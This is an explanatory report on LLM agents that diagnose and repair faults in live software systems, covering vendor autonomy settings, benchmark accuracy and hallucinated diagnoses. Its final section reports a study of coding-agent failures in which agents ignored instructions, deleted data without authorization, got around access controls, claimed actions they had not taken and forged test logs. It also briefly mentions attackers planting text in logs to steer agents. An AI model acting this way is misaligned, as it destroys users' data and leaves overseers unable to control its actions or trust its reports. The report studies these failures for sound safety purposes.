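# Hallucination, adversarial manipulation and limited explainability in LLM agents that manage production systems

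## How LLM agents manage production systems

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Companies now use such agents to manage live software. When something breaks, the agent searches the system's records for the cause, then recommends a repair or carries one out, in some configurations without human approval. This is part of AIOps, the use of AI to detect, diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. The research firm Gartner introduced the term in 2016, according to a survey of 183 papers by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025). Earlier AIOps tools used models that engineers trained for one task on one software system, and most attempts at automatic repair only sorted incidents or suggested a solution. A language model can process logs from an unfamiliar system,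 write a command and call the tool that runs it, so one program can now handle a fault from alarm to repair.

### What a production system is, and what happens when it fails

A production system is the live software, data and infrastructure that users depend on, as opposed to the test or staging copies where engineers first try out changes. Many large production systems consist of small programs (microservices) that call each other over a network. A single online order may pass through a dozen of them. Kubernetes, which is widely used infrastructure software, starts and stops copies of these programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Teams release new versions of the programs frequently, and many failures start with a new release.

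When a system fails, monitoring software alerts the engineer on call. She works out how many users the failure affects and looks for the fault, but she often tries to stop the damage before she fully understands the cause. She may restart a program, add machines, send traffic elsewhere or perform a rollback, which restores the previous version. Such repairs are called remediation. Root-cause analysis is the search for the original fault behind a set of symptoms, and it can continue for days after users stop noticing problems.

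Engineers rely on telemetry, the records that a system makes of its own behaviour. Zhang and colleagues divide it into metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as processor load or the share of requests that fail. Logs are written records of single events, such as an error message, a login or a completed payment. A trace follows one request through all the services that handle it, which helps an engineer find where it slowed down or failed. Zhang and colleagues note that metrics often go missing in transmission or storage while the system itself is healthy, and that failures in the monitoring infrastructure can leave gaps in traces. Logs also contain text that outsiders supply, such as the web address a visitor requested, so an attacker can use them to place text where an agent may read it.

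### The agent's cycle

An agent works from the same telemetry, and a trigger starts its work on an incident. Customers of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the profession of keeping such systems running) write response plans that route matching alerts or tickets to an agent, as *Create an incident response plan in Azure SRE Agent* explains. The agent can also start on a schedule. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a DevOps Agent that begins an investigation when an alarm goes off, and since September 2026 its customers can also run agents of their own design whenever a connected system reports an event, according to AWS's *What's new*.

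The agent then conducts its analysis through tool calls. The language model only produces text and has no connection to any server. The program around it recognises some of that text as a tool call, a structured request to carry out a command, a query or an API operation (an instruction from one program to another). For example, a tool call might specify a log-search tool, a service and a ten-minute window. The program runs the search with the agent's credentials and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model then produces another call or a conclusion.

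Microsoft's *Automate Incident Response* describes a web application that returns HTTP 500 errors, the standard code for a server-side failure. The agent follows a runbook uploaded by the customer, a written procedure for this kind of fault, and checks the services the application depends on, then its database connection pool, then recent deployments. If the agent has stored notes from a similar incident, it recognises the pattern and skips part of the search. This saves time but can mislead the agent if the similar incidents have different causes.

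The choice of queries matters because the model can read only a small fraction of the available data, and the agent's diagnosis leaves out anything its queries fail to retrieve. In *Intent-based System Design and Operation*, a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, Anand, Irvene and colleagues (2025) write that large cloud systems generate billions of traces and petabytes of logs in a day.

Remediation is another tool call, but one that changes the system. A careful agent then checks the telemetry to see whether the repair worked. Datadog's *Bits Remediation*, the manual for the monitoring company's repair agent, warns that a check straight after the action may return "Not resolved yet" because the measurement window still includes errors from before the fix. An agent that trusted this result could attempt another repair on a system that was already recovering.

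Long before language models, operators automated repairs with scripts that run the same action every time. Microsoft presents the agent's flexibility as its advantage over scripts, because it might respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. But engineers can read a script line by line before an incident, while they cannot read an agent's next action in advance, and the agent may act differently even when the request is identical. Google warns in *Troubleshoot issues with Gemini Cloud Assist investigations* that running the same investigation twice can produce slightly different results, partly because the model's output is probabilistic.

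### A web shop after a bad release

In an invented example of this cycle, a web shop runs separate services for its catalogue, cart, checkout and payments. At 14:00 its engineers release version 42 of the checkout service. By 14:06 the share of failed requests has risen from 0.2% to 8%, and an alert starts the agent. Metrics show that nearly all the failures are in checkout. The same error, about a missing discount field, recurs in the checkout logs, and traces end before the request reaches payments. The release history shows that version 42 was released shortly before the first error. The agent concludes that the release caused the failures and rolls checkout back to version 41. At 14:20 the error rate is back to 0.2%.

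Some commercial products are designed for this kind of case. In an example from Datadog, the company's agent traces rising error rates to a faulty Kubernetes deployment and rolls it back once the user approves. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar incident, in which a service is slow after a routine deployment.

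| Step | What the agent must read | What it must treat as true | What it needs permission to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The alert and the shop's normal error rate | Customers really are seeing failures; the monitor is not at fault | Receive alerts |
| Diagnosis | Metrics, logs, traces, release history | The records are genuine and complete enough; version 42 caused the errors and did not merely precede them | Query telemetry and release records |
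| Rollback | The running version, the previous one, any database changes in the release | Version 41 still works with today's data; the command points at the live checkout service | Change the checkout service |
| Check | A fresh error rate | The rollback produced the recovery, and the recovery will last | Query metrics again |

Only the rollback requires permission to change anything. But permissions don't help with the third column. A cloud provider's access system can verify that the agent is allowed to change the checkout service, but not that version 42 caused the errors. If version 42 also renamed a column in the orders database, rolling back to version 41 would make every order fail, because version 41 looks for the old column name. The agent would have turned an 8% error rate into a total outage with a command it was authorized to run.

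### Recommending, acting after approval, acting alone

Products differ in who carries out the rollback. Some agents only suggest a command, which an engineer then runs. Others prepare the command and run it once someone approves. A third kind runs the command without approval and reports afterwards. Datadog offers all three for infrastructure repairs, though the third is available only in a preview programme.

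Bilal and colleagues define a level of autonomy more precisely, by which tools the agent can use to read data, which it can use to make changes, and which gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks, approvals or a trial on a small share of traffic. Under this definition, calling an agent "autonomous" is incomplete without specifying its tools and gates. An agent that acts alone but can only restart one test server is less dangerous than one that waits for approval but has administrator rights over a whole company's cloud account.

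Microsoft builds the same separation into its product. Permissions determine which resources the agent can reach, and a "run mode" determines whether it must request approval before acting. Autonomous mode requires no approval, while Review mode requires it only for operations on Azure infrastructure. Microsoft states that, even in Review mode, the agent can send emails, post to its chat service Teams and query outside data sources without approval, unless the customer adds further rules.

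Coding agents are hard to place in this scheme. They are LLM agents that write and edit software, usually in a developer's editor or command line, and may not have been bought to run operations. Many propose code changes that a colleague reviews before they reach users. But a developer's machine often holds a database password or a cloud access key, and a coding agent that can run commands there can use these credentials to reach production. It is then acting as an operations agent, even if it is sold as a coding tool. Its autonomy depends on the editor's approval settings and on what the credentials give access to, and the safeguards of a dedicated operations product may not apply. Operations agents are also appearing in developers' tools, which further blurs the boundary. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google offers its database-operations agent through command-line tools and code editors.

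### Why a mistake costs more here than in a chat

An operations agent can act on its own mistakes, whereas a wrong answer in a chat has no effect until somebody uses it. Bilal and colleagues warn that a misunderstood dashboard or an unclear manual can therefore lead to a change that affects the service's availability. The change can also be large, as in Datadog's example of its approval screen, which shows a repair to the same deployment on four production clusters, with a separate button for each. Without the buttons, an agent could alter all four before an engineer opened the notification.

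Engineers cannot undo some of these changes. The effects of a restart pass with time, and engineers can fix a bad rollback by releasing the newer version again, but they cannot recover a database deleted without a backup or the orders that customers abandoned during an outage.

An agent's mistake can also spread to other services. If the agent wrongly restarts the shop's payment service, checkout requests pile up while they wait for it, which slows the cart, and soon several services raise alerts. These alerts become part of the telemetry the agent reads, so it may mistake failures it caused for further symptoms of the original fault and act again.

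Putting a language model in this position creates three risks. Hallucination is output that the agent presents as fact although neither its evidence nor the real system supports it, such as blaming version 42 for errors that an expired security certificate caused. Adversarial manipulation happens when an outsider places text where the model will read it, such as in a log line or a support ticket, and that text changes what the agent does. Limited explainability means that people cannot reliably establish why the agent chose the rollback, even with a full record of its output.

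Researchers have not given hallucination, adversarial manipulation and limited explainability equal attention. In 2025, Anand and colleagues listed hallucination and explainability, but not manipulation, among the obstacles to self-managing cloud systems. Bilal and colleagues include manipulation, but they found 28 studies that directly evaluate language models on operational work and class only one as mainly about security.

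### What providers sell, and what the defaults allow

InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026) reports that AWS made its DevOps Agent generally available in 2026. On 25 August, AWS added "directed actions", which are operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available by default, but an administrator must enable those that create or modify resources. The consultancy Classmethod tried the feature that month and described the results in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. An operator had to approve every write operation each time, and the agent received permissions only for the approved operations.

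Google has also been cautious about letting agents make changes. Its Gemini Cloud Assist investigations read logs, metrics and configurations and suggested causes and fixes. They had an access token, which Google says the feature never uses to change data. Google Cloud lists the feature as deprecated from 10 April 2026, with limits on creating and running investigations. A replacement is in private preview, and Google says in *Gemini Cloud Assist* that the assistant acts only with explicit user authorization. The database agent likewise carries out repairs once engineers approve them. Datadog allows an infrastructure action, whether approved or autonomous, only if an administrator's rule (a "guardrail") covers both the action and its target.

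Microsoft's defaults are nominally the most permissive of the four. A new agent starts in Review mode, but that setting applies only where an incident response plan or scheduled task has no mode of its own, and new plans and tasks start in Autonomous mode. However, the agent has read-only permissions over a customer's resources unless someone raises them. With all these defaults in place, an incident starts an investigation without anyone's approval, but the agent requests temporary access when it tries to change something. Once an administrator grants the higher permission level, a plan left in its default mode can restart or reconfigure production services without approval.

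Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review mode for production incidents and two to four weeks of observation before customers switch anything to Autonomous. In one blog post, Microsoft advises human review especially for the two most severe classes of alert when they affect critical systems, but then describes a demo in which its agent handles the second most severe class with no approval step. At its 2026 Ignite conference, the company announced preview connectors that let the agent investigate in AWS and Google Cloud, and a separate read-only version that only proposes fixes.

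The number of organisations running such agents is hard to establish because the large figures come from the sellers. Microsoft reported more than 1,300 agents inside the company and over 35,000 incidents mitigated when it put Azure SRE Agent on general sale in March 2026. By August, in *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), it claimed over 3,000 internal services and more than 1.5 million incidents processed, "up to 50%" of them resolved without human intervention. The two incident counts are not comparable, because an agent can process an incident without mitigating it. "Up to 50%" is also only a maximum, and the announcement gives neither an average nor a definition of "resolved". The figures do support the limited conclusion that one very large operator routinely uses agents that act without a person.

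Independent evidence covers much less. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to 28 August 2026 and found 13 operational systems that researchers had evaluated. One was a read-only assistant, seven did analysis by querying tools, and five could plan or execute limited changes. No study tested the full sequence of proposing a change, verifying it independently, executing it and rolling it back. Sellers' claims about unattended repair therefore rest largely on the sellers' own measurements. The survey is a poor guide to market share, since companies often describe their internal systems only in product documents or not at all.

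Much of the experimental work takes place in simulated production systems, where a bad command harms nobody. A prominent example is AIOpsLab, an open-source framework from Microsoft and university researchers. It installs a microservice application, such as a hotel-booking site, on a Kubernetes cluster, sends it artificial user traffic and injects a fault. The agent can read telemetry and run commands through tool calls. AIOpsLab then scores whether the agent detects the fault, locates it, identifies its cause and repairs it. Unlike operators in a real incident, the experimenters know the right answer because they planted the fault. However, the applications are far smaller than a commercial cloud service, and planted faults are usually more clear-cut than natural ones, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent would cope with a real outage.

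## False statements about what is wrong with a system

When the web shop's agent blamed version 42 for the failed orders, its diagnosis rested on three claims: failures rose soon after 14:00, the checkout logs contain an error about a discount field, and the new version produces this error. Any of these claims can be false on its own, so it makes sense to check each one against the agent's evidence and the real system. If neither supports a claim that the agent presents as fact, the claim is a hallucination.

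An agent that trusts a faulty monitor makes an error but does not hallucinate, because the evidence it had supported its claim. A correct diagnosis can still contain hallucinations, for example if the agent rightly blames version 42 but cites an alert that never occurred.

| Type of error | What the agent writes | What is true | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | "Payments raised a memory alert at 14:02." | No such alert exists. | Yes |
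| Misread evidence | "Payments has crashed, because it is receiving no requests." | Payments is healthy. The requests fail in checkout and never reach it. | Yes |
| Unsupported causal claim | "Heavy load on the catalogue caused the checkout errors." | The load did rise, but nothing connects it to the errors. | Yes |
| Honest wrong guess | "Version 42 is the likeliest cause. I have not checked the security certificates." | A certificate expired at 14:01. | No |

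An engineer can expose a fabricated alert with one search of the monitoring system. Misread evidence is harder to catch because the record is genuine and only the interpretation is wrong. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined 154 failed investigations by one agent framework, 50 of which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 86% of those 50, the model misread which side of a call between two services a record described, which can make a service affected by a fault look like its source. In 54%, the model never tested the link it claimed between the calling service and the called service.

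A wrong diagnosis does less damage when it is presented as a guess, because the engineer then knows what to check next. Presenting it this way doesn't help if an autonomous agent rolls back a change on a guess as readily as on a confirmed cause.

### Why models name a cause instead of abstaining

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The paper proves that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the error rate it would have at the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate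 on at least 20% of birthdays.

Production systems contain many such facts. An agent can't infer a particular certificate's expiry date from general patterns, and a private company's records are unlikely to be in the training text. The proof does not cover diagnosis directly, because an agent can look these facts up, but it suggests that an agent will sometimes state them incorrectly when it doesn't.

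The second stage, post-training, could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose an agent is 60% confident that version 42 is at fault. Naming it earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Naming a cause still scores better at 5% confidence. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

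Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Blaming version 42 at 60% confidence therefore scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average, and the model does better by abstaining. A rule like this reflects operations more closely, because a wrong rollback can do much more harm than one more query.

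Human ratings may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose preferences developers use in training often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. However, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so operators can trade some usefulness for fewer false statements. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well how likely they are to be right, but that evidence comes from multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which are much simpler than diagnosing an outage.

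### Missing telemetry and too much telemetry

Gaps in the telemetry make a false diagnosis more likely because the agent must decide what each gap means. A metric may vanish because a network dropped it, or because the service that produced it is down. Lu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet had taken silence, a flat line or missing data as a sign of health in 30% of its failed investigations. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-plus, the other model they examined, did so in 44% of its own.

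*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows several agents through one such case. In a test application, the cart service could no longer connect to the inventory service. The fault was in inventory, but inventory raised no errors because requests had stopped reaching it. Cart logged 609 refused connections, up from 43 before the fault. Two agents wrongly blamed cart. One had followed a written procedure with no step for reading logs, and the other had compared only services close to the original alert, so it never examined inventory. Agents that wrote their own queries found the refused connections, saw that inventory's traffic had fallen to zero and identified inventory as the faulty service.

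An agent with too much telemetry must choose among many genuine anomalies. Zhang and colleagues note that a large system can have thousands of metrics that each produce a new value every second. One fault disturbs many of them, and the most prominent anomaly often comes from a service affected by the fault rather than the one that caused it. In 42% of the Claude Sonnet failures, the model gave too much weight to the most prominent anomaly.

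### 48,000 simulated diagnoses

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses to measure how often models reason badly about faults and which mistakes matter most. The runs took 228 days of computing time and used faults from two public datasets. GAIA supplied 152 faults of five types from an application with 24 components, and OpenRCA supplied 148 faults of 15 types from a demonstration shop with 60 components.

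Conventional software first turned the raw telemetry into alerts. The model received these alerts, along with either a map of the system's components and connections or tools for exploring it. It had to rank three likely causes, giving each a location, a type of fault, the path along which the fault had spread and a justification.

All six models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them: Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a compact version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers compared three workflows. In "Straight-Shot", the model received everything at once and answered in a single pass. In "ReAct", it alternated between reasoning and tool calls. In "Plan-and-Execute", it wrote a plan first and adjusted it after each step. DeepSeek-R1 did not support tool calls, so it was tested only in Straight-Shot.

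Accuracy was low even when a run counted as correct if any of its three hypotheses had both the right location and the right type of fault. The best scores were 0.36 on GAIA and about 0.09 on OpenRCA, both from the larger Qwen model. Random guessing would score 0.06 and 0.004, so the models did extract some useful information from the alerts. But an agent that carries out repairs will usually act on its first hypothesis, and the best scores for first hypotheses were only 0.31 and 0.035.

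Tools did not reliably help. The larger Qwen did slightly better without them on GAIA and slightly better with them on OpenRCA. The smaller Qwen failed with execution errors in 87% of its Plan-and-Execute runs. In ReAct, it explored the map in only 23% of runs and had to guess how the fault had spread in the rest. Tools did help Llama 3.3 propose valid paths on GAIA, where 78% of its Plan-and-Execute runs included one among the three hypotheses, compared with 61% of its Straight-Shot runs. However, a path counts as valid if it exists on the map, even if the fault did not follow it.

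The researchers also withheld one type of telemetry at a time. Without metrics, the models typically lost 7 to 15 percentage points in locating the fault, and without logs they became worse at naming its type. Without traces, they often improved. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on the calls in them and missed rarer but more useful signals. This supports the view that extra telemetry can mislead an agent, at least one that is weak at sorting it.

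To study the agents' reasoning, Riddell and colleagues read samples of the output and defined 16 types of failure in three groups. Procedural failures concern how the agent investigates, such as repeating a step without progress. Failures specific to root-cause analysis include misreading a metric and blaming the component that observed a symptom rather than the one that caused it. General failures include invented evidence, contradictions and logical fallacies. OpenAI's GPT-5, which was not one of the six models tested, then labelled the failures in 3,073 traces.

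The most common class consisted of general failures within a single hypothesis: fabricated evidence, evidence too weak for the conclusion, events in the wrong order and causal claims without support. But four other failures best predicted a wrong answer: anchoring (settling on one explanation too early), stalling, arbitrary selection of evidence and failure to update a belief when later results contradicted it. Each was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, a relative drop of at least 45%.

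The design of the task may explain part of this difference. Models had to offer three hypotheses even when they had grounds for only one, and they often guessed at the others. The first hypothesis can be right even if the third cites a fabricated alert. This requirement also illustrates the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe, since it gave models no reason to stop after one well-supported answer. But the four predictors may also matter apart from the task's design. An agent can discard a false claim when a later query contradicts it, unless it has anchored on that claim or ignores the result.

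These results have limits. Each simulated case had one fault, while several can overlap in a real outage. The researchers tested six models that a company could run on its own machines, all of which are now old. A model labelled the traces, and a check by two of the researchers showed close agreement but covered only 30 traces. The associations do not prove causation, because a hard case can cause both stalling and a wrong answer. The labels also describe what the models wrote, which may not reveal how they reached their answers.

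### How much newer models have changed the picture

When OpenRCA first appeared, the best model solved about 11% of its 335 cases, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). Models released in 2026 are far better at finding the faulty component. Bi and colleagues pooled 90 cases from eight public sources, including OpenRCA and ITBench, a benchmark of IT automation tasks. They ran several models inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which let each model write its own analysis code. GPT-6 Astra's first answer was right in 86.7% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol's in 87.0%, against 5.5% for a random ranking. With extra reasoning effort, Sol reached 88.9%. Lu and colleagues report 90.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 500 cases from another benchmark, RCABench.

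Tool use now helps as well. GPT-6.1 Sol was right in 74.4% of cases when it had to answer in one pass from evidence that a program had selected, almost 13 percentage points lower than with Codex. The result of Riddell and colleagues on tool use therefore seems to reflect the weakness of their models.

The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, however. Bi and colleagues required only the right location, while Riddell and colleagues also required the right type of fault. Bi and colleagues also kept only 348 of the 542 cases they screened. They excluded cases with several faults and cases where neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the telemetry, though an engineer on call has to handle incidents with poor records too.

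Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in *Cloud-OpsBench* using a combined measure of diagnostic accuracy. The best score was 0.78 on Online Boutique, a demonstration shop. Riddell and colleagues' OpenRCA cases came from the same shop but involved different faults.

| Study | Models | What counts as correct | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues | Six older open-weight models | Right location and fault type in one of three answers | 36% on GAIA, 9% on OpenRCA |
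| Wang and colleagues | Eleven models, including GPT-5 | A combined measure of accuracy | 78% and 68% on two applications |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen 3.5-plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Right service in the single answer | 90% |
| Bi and colleagues | Six models from 2026 | Right component in the first answer | 89% |

Only five of the 90 cases come from ITBench and none from AIOpsLab, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do on either benchmark. They do show that the best models no longer have low accuracy when a system has one fault and good records. But at 87% accuracy, the first answer is still wrong in about one case in eight, which is a high rate for an agent that acts without approval.

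The finding that models make poorly supported claims has held up better. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5 named the right cause without gathering the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. Lu and colleagues compared each model's account of how a fault had spread with a path that annotators had verified. Even when Claude Sonnet found the right service, its account scored only 0.67 out of 1 for the links between services. Qwen scored nearly the same, 0.66, although its rate of finding the right service was 10.8 percentage points lower.

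Other tests show the same gap. Lu and colleagues cite results from OpenRCA 2.0, a later version of the benchmark, in which 76.0% of agents identified a correct service but only 61.5% followed a verified path to it. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for faults in data pipelines, also reports lucky guesses among agents' correct answers. A lucky guess gives engineers unwarranted confidence in the agent's next diagnosis. It can also lead to the wrong repair, since restarting the right service will not help if the fault is in its configuration.

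Some kinds of failure also appear to persist as models improve. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a run of the full OpenRCA benchmark on five models, in which the main failures occurred in both the weaker and the stronger models, and changing the prompt did not remove them. Most tests also still leave out overlapping faults, as Riddell and colleagues did. One attempt to include them is *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark that runs a live system continuously and introduces new faults while earlier ones are still active.

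### How errors add up over a long investigation

Small error rates matter when an investigation has many steps. If each of 50 independent steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole run has about a 60% chance of having no errors (0.99^50). At 95% per step, that chance falls to about 8%. For 99% of such runs to have no errors, each step would have to be right about 99.98% of the time.

Fifty steps is realistic for some agents. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code averaged about 54 rounds of queries per case when it ran on Qwen. In the tests by Bi and colleagues, Codex needed only eight or nine model calls. If each call had a 99% chance of being correct, about 92% of those runs would have no errors.

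But the steps of an investigation are not independent, so the calculation can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. It is too optimistic if one mistake leads to others. The model rereads a false conclusion before each later step, so an agent that wrongly decides at step 5 that the payments service has crashed may spend the next 20 steps looking for the reason. The formula gives the share of runs with no errors but doesn't measure how badly the others go wrong. The model may also become less reliable as the text it reads grows longer, and then fewer than 60% of runs would be free of errors.

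The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent notices its mistakes. In the inventory case, one agent wrote a faulty database query, saw the error message and corrected the query on its own. A run can therefore contain errors and still end in the right diagnosis.

Errors also tend to cluster in hard cases, which leaves more of the easy cases free of errors than the formula predicts. This clustering can be strong. Bi and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol three times on every case. If all cases were equally hard and each run had an independent 87% chance of success, Sol would solve about 34% of the cases in some runs but not others. The actual figure was 7% to 8%. Most of Sol's failures were on cases it failed every time, so running it again would rarely help. The much weaker GPT-6 Luna was less consistent, with mixed results on about a third of the cases.

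### Checks on a diagnosis before anyone acts on it

Conventional software can check whether an alert exists, whether the supposed cause came before the symptom and whether the two services are connected. Riddell and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, along with a test of whether the evidence is sufficient. Checking that the alert exists would catch the fabricated memory alert in the web shop. But if a certificate expired a minute after the release of version 42 and an agent blamed the release for the resulting errors, the false diagnosis would pass the checks for existence, timing and connection. The release is real, came before the errors and changed the service that failed.

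Lu and colleagues built a prototype in which one part ties the agent's investigation to evidence and another verifies its diagnosis. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in every configuration they tested. They designed the checks around failures on one benchmark and tested them on two others, so the gains are less likely to depend on one set of cases. But one of those two benchmarks had only 57 cases, so a gain of 3.5 points there would mean just two more correct diagnoses. They tested the prototype on Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, but not on Claude Sonnet, which had less room to improve.

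Researchers disagree about how much of the investigation to leave to the model. *EviRCA* (2026) argues that free exploration of raw telemetry is costly and unstable. It uses fixed code to detect anomalies and extract the evidence, and the model reasons only at the end. This makes it harder for the model to invent evidence, but the code can leave out the record that matters. Bi and colleagues found that agents with procedures built into their code were right in 16% to 53% of cases on three mid-tier models, compared with 65% to 77% for simpler agents that left the reasoning to the model. They did not test EviRCA, because it needs a handwritten adapter for each system, so the dispute remains open. Their results suggest that checking the finished diagnosis is safer than fixing the procedure for reaching it.

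Retrieval, which gives the model documents such as runbooks and past incident reports, has a similar weakness. It works well when the documents fit the fault, but when they do not, or when a search finds nothing, the model still has an incentive to guess, as Kalai and colleagues point out. *Beyond Microservices* reports that written procedures raised one agent's accuracy from about 35% to 64%. When Bi and colleagues rebuilt this agent, its accuracy was 53%. The rebuilt agent is the one in the inventory case whose procedure had no step for reading logs. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the original agent chose its procedure using the type of fault given in the alert, and Bi and colleagues withheld that information.

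In tests by Bi and colleagues, increasing the same model's reasoning effort improved accuracy by only two to four points and took 1.5 to 4 times as long.

Review by a second model is more promising, but the reviewer needs to run its own queries. If it reads only the first agent's summary, it cannot tell when that agent missed evidence, which is common in failed investigations. Using a different model may not be enough, because Lu and colleagues found that two models in the same agent framework failed in more similar ways than one model did across different frameworks. A second agent with a different design is therefore more likely to catch the first one's mistakes. The review need not add much delay, since GPT-6.1 Sol took about 45 seconds per case in its fastest accurate setup.

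Reviewers cannot confirm a cause that left no trace in the telemetry. Bi and colleagues excluded 56 of the 542 cases they screened because they found no evidence of the fault in the records. In such an incident, the agent should say that it does not know the cause, but this answer would earn no points on most benchmarks.

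## Invented commands and mistaken targets

An agent acts on its diagnosis through a tool call. Even if the agent correctly identifies version 42 as the cause, it can still be wrong about whether the command exists, what the command targets, how far its effects reach or whether it worked.

| What the agent wrongly believes | Example in the web shop | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The command exists | The agent calls a tool named "undo release", which the shop does not have. | The call returns an error and nothing changes. |
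| The target is the right one | The agent means to roll back checkout in staging, but the command names the production cluster. | Production goes back to an older version. |
| The effects stop at the target | The agent clears a cache to fix checkout, but the cart service keeps its data in the same cache. | Every customer's cart is empty. |
| The command worked | The agent reports that checkout is back on version 41, but the rollback is still waiting in a queue. | Orders keep failing while the engineer turns to other work. |

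Of these errors, only the invented command leaves the shop as it was.

### Why an invented command usually fails

If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the program that runs the agent cannot find it in its list of tools and returns an error. APIs and databases do the same for operations and tables that do not exist. The agent reads the error and tries something else, as one agent did after its faulty query in the inventory case, so the mistake delays the work by a few seconds.

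The server checks that the operation and the target exist and that the agent's credentials cover both. A valid command with the wrong target can pass all of these checks because the request doesn't include which target the agent meant. A reader might notice the mistake if the target has a name such as "checkout-staging", but many cloud services identify a resource only by a string of random characters.

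Invented details can still do harm when execution continues despite them. Some APIs ignore any parameter they do not recognise. If an agent adds a made-up "dry run" setting to a delete request, expecting a rehearsal, such an API ignores the setting and deletes the data. A made-up folder name can also cause data loss if a script moves into that folder and then deletes everything in the current folder. The move fails because the folder does not exist, and unless the script stops at its first error, it deletes the contents of the folder it started in.

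Invented package names carry a similar risk. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers install by name. If a stranger has published one under the invented name, the installation succeeds and the stranger's code can run. An attacker would have many such names to choose from. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) cites a test by Spracklen and colleagues in which 16 models produced more than 205,000 distinct invented package names across 576,000 code samples.

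### What 547 reported failures contain

Al Hasan and Biswas looked for harm that coding agents cause during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They screened 68,816 academic papers from 22 conferences and journals, published from 2020 to 2025, and kept 185. They also collected 16,586 "issues", or problem reports from users, from 13 code repositories on GitHub, including the one for Anthropic's Claude Code.

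Three open-weight language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789. The lead author and two annotators then read these and removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs that had done no operational harm, leaving 547 confirmed failures. The researchers sorted these into 33 types of risk, and an issue could belong to more than one type. On two trial sets of 30 and 39 issues, the annotators' labels matched the lead author's almost perfectly.

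| Type of failure | What the agent did | Issues | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Ignored an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | Permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorization | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorization bypass | Got around an access control | 100 | 18.3% |
| Deception | Claimed an action with no evidence of having done it | 86 | 15.7% |
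| Fabrication | Also forged evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | Presented flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| API hallucination | Called a function that does not exist in a real library | 10 | 1.8% |
| Package hallucination | Used a package that does not exist | 1 | 0.2% |
| Environment hallucination | Assumed files or folders that do not exist | 1 | 0.2% |

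The three types that consist of inventing something account for only 12 labels in total. This fits the argument that invented commands usually fail harmlessly, but it doesn't show that they are rare, because few people would report an error that the agent recovered from within seconds.

Hallucination is much more common among the causes. The annotators also recorded what contributed to each failure, and in 136 issues, about a quarter, they found that the agent had a plausible but false picture of the system or its own plan. In one issue, an agent relied on a project document that was eight days out of date, concluded that a working login system was broken and proposed deleting it. Every command in such a plan would have been valid. Most of the damage from false beliefs therefore seems to come from real commands. The evidence on causes is weaker than the evidence on outcomes, however, because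 users' reports rarely include a full record of what the agent did, and the annotators had to infer causes from what users wrote.

Researchers have instead concentrated on things that models invent. Al Hasan and Biswas count six of the 185 papers on invented packages and four on invented API functions, but none on destructive operations. The two collections differ too much to compare frequencies directly, but anyone who judged the danger from the literature alone would expect the wrong kind of failure.

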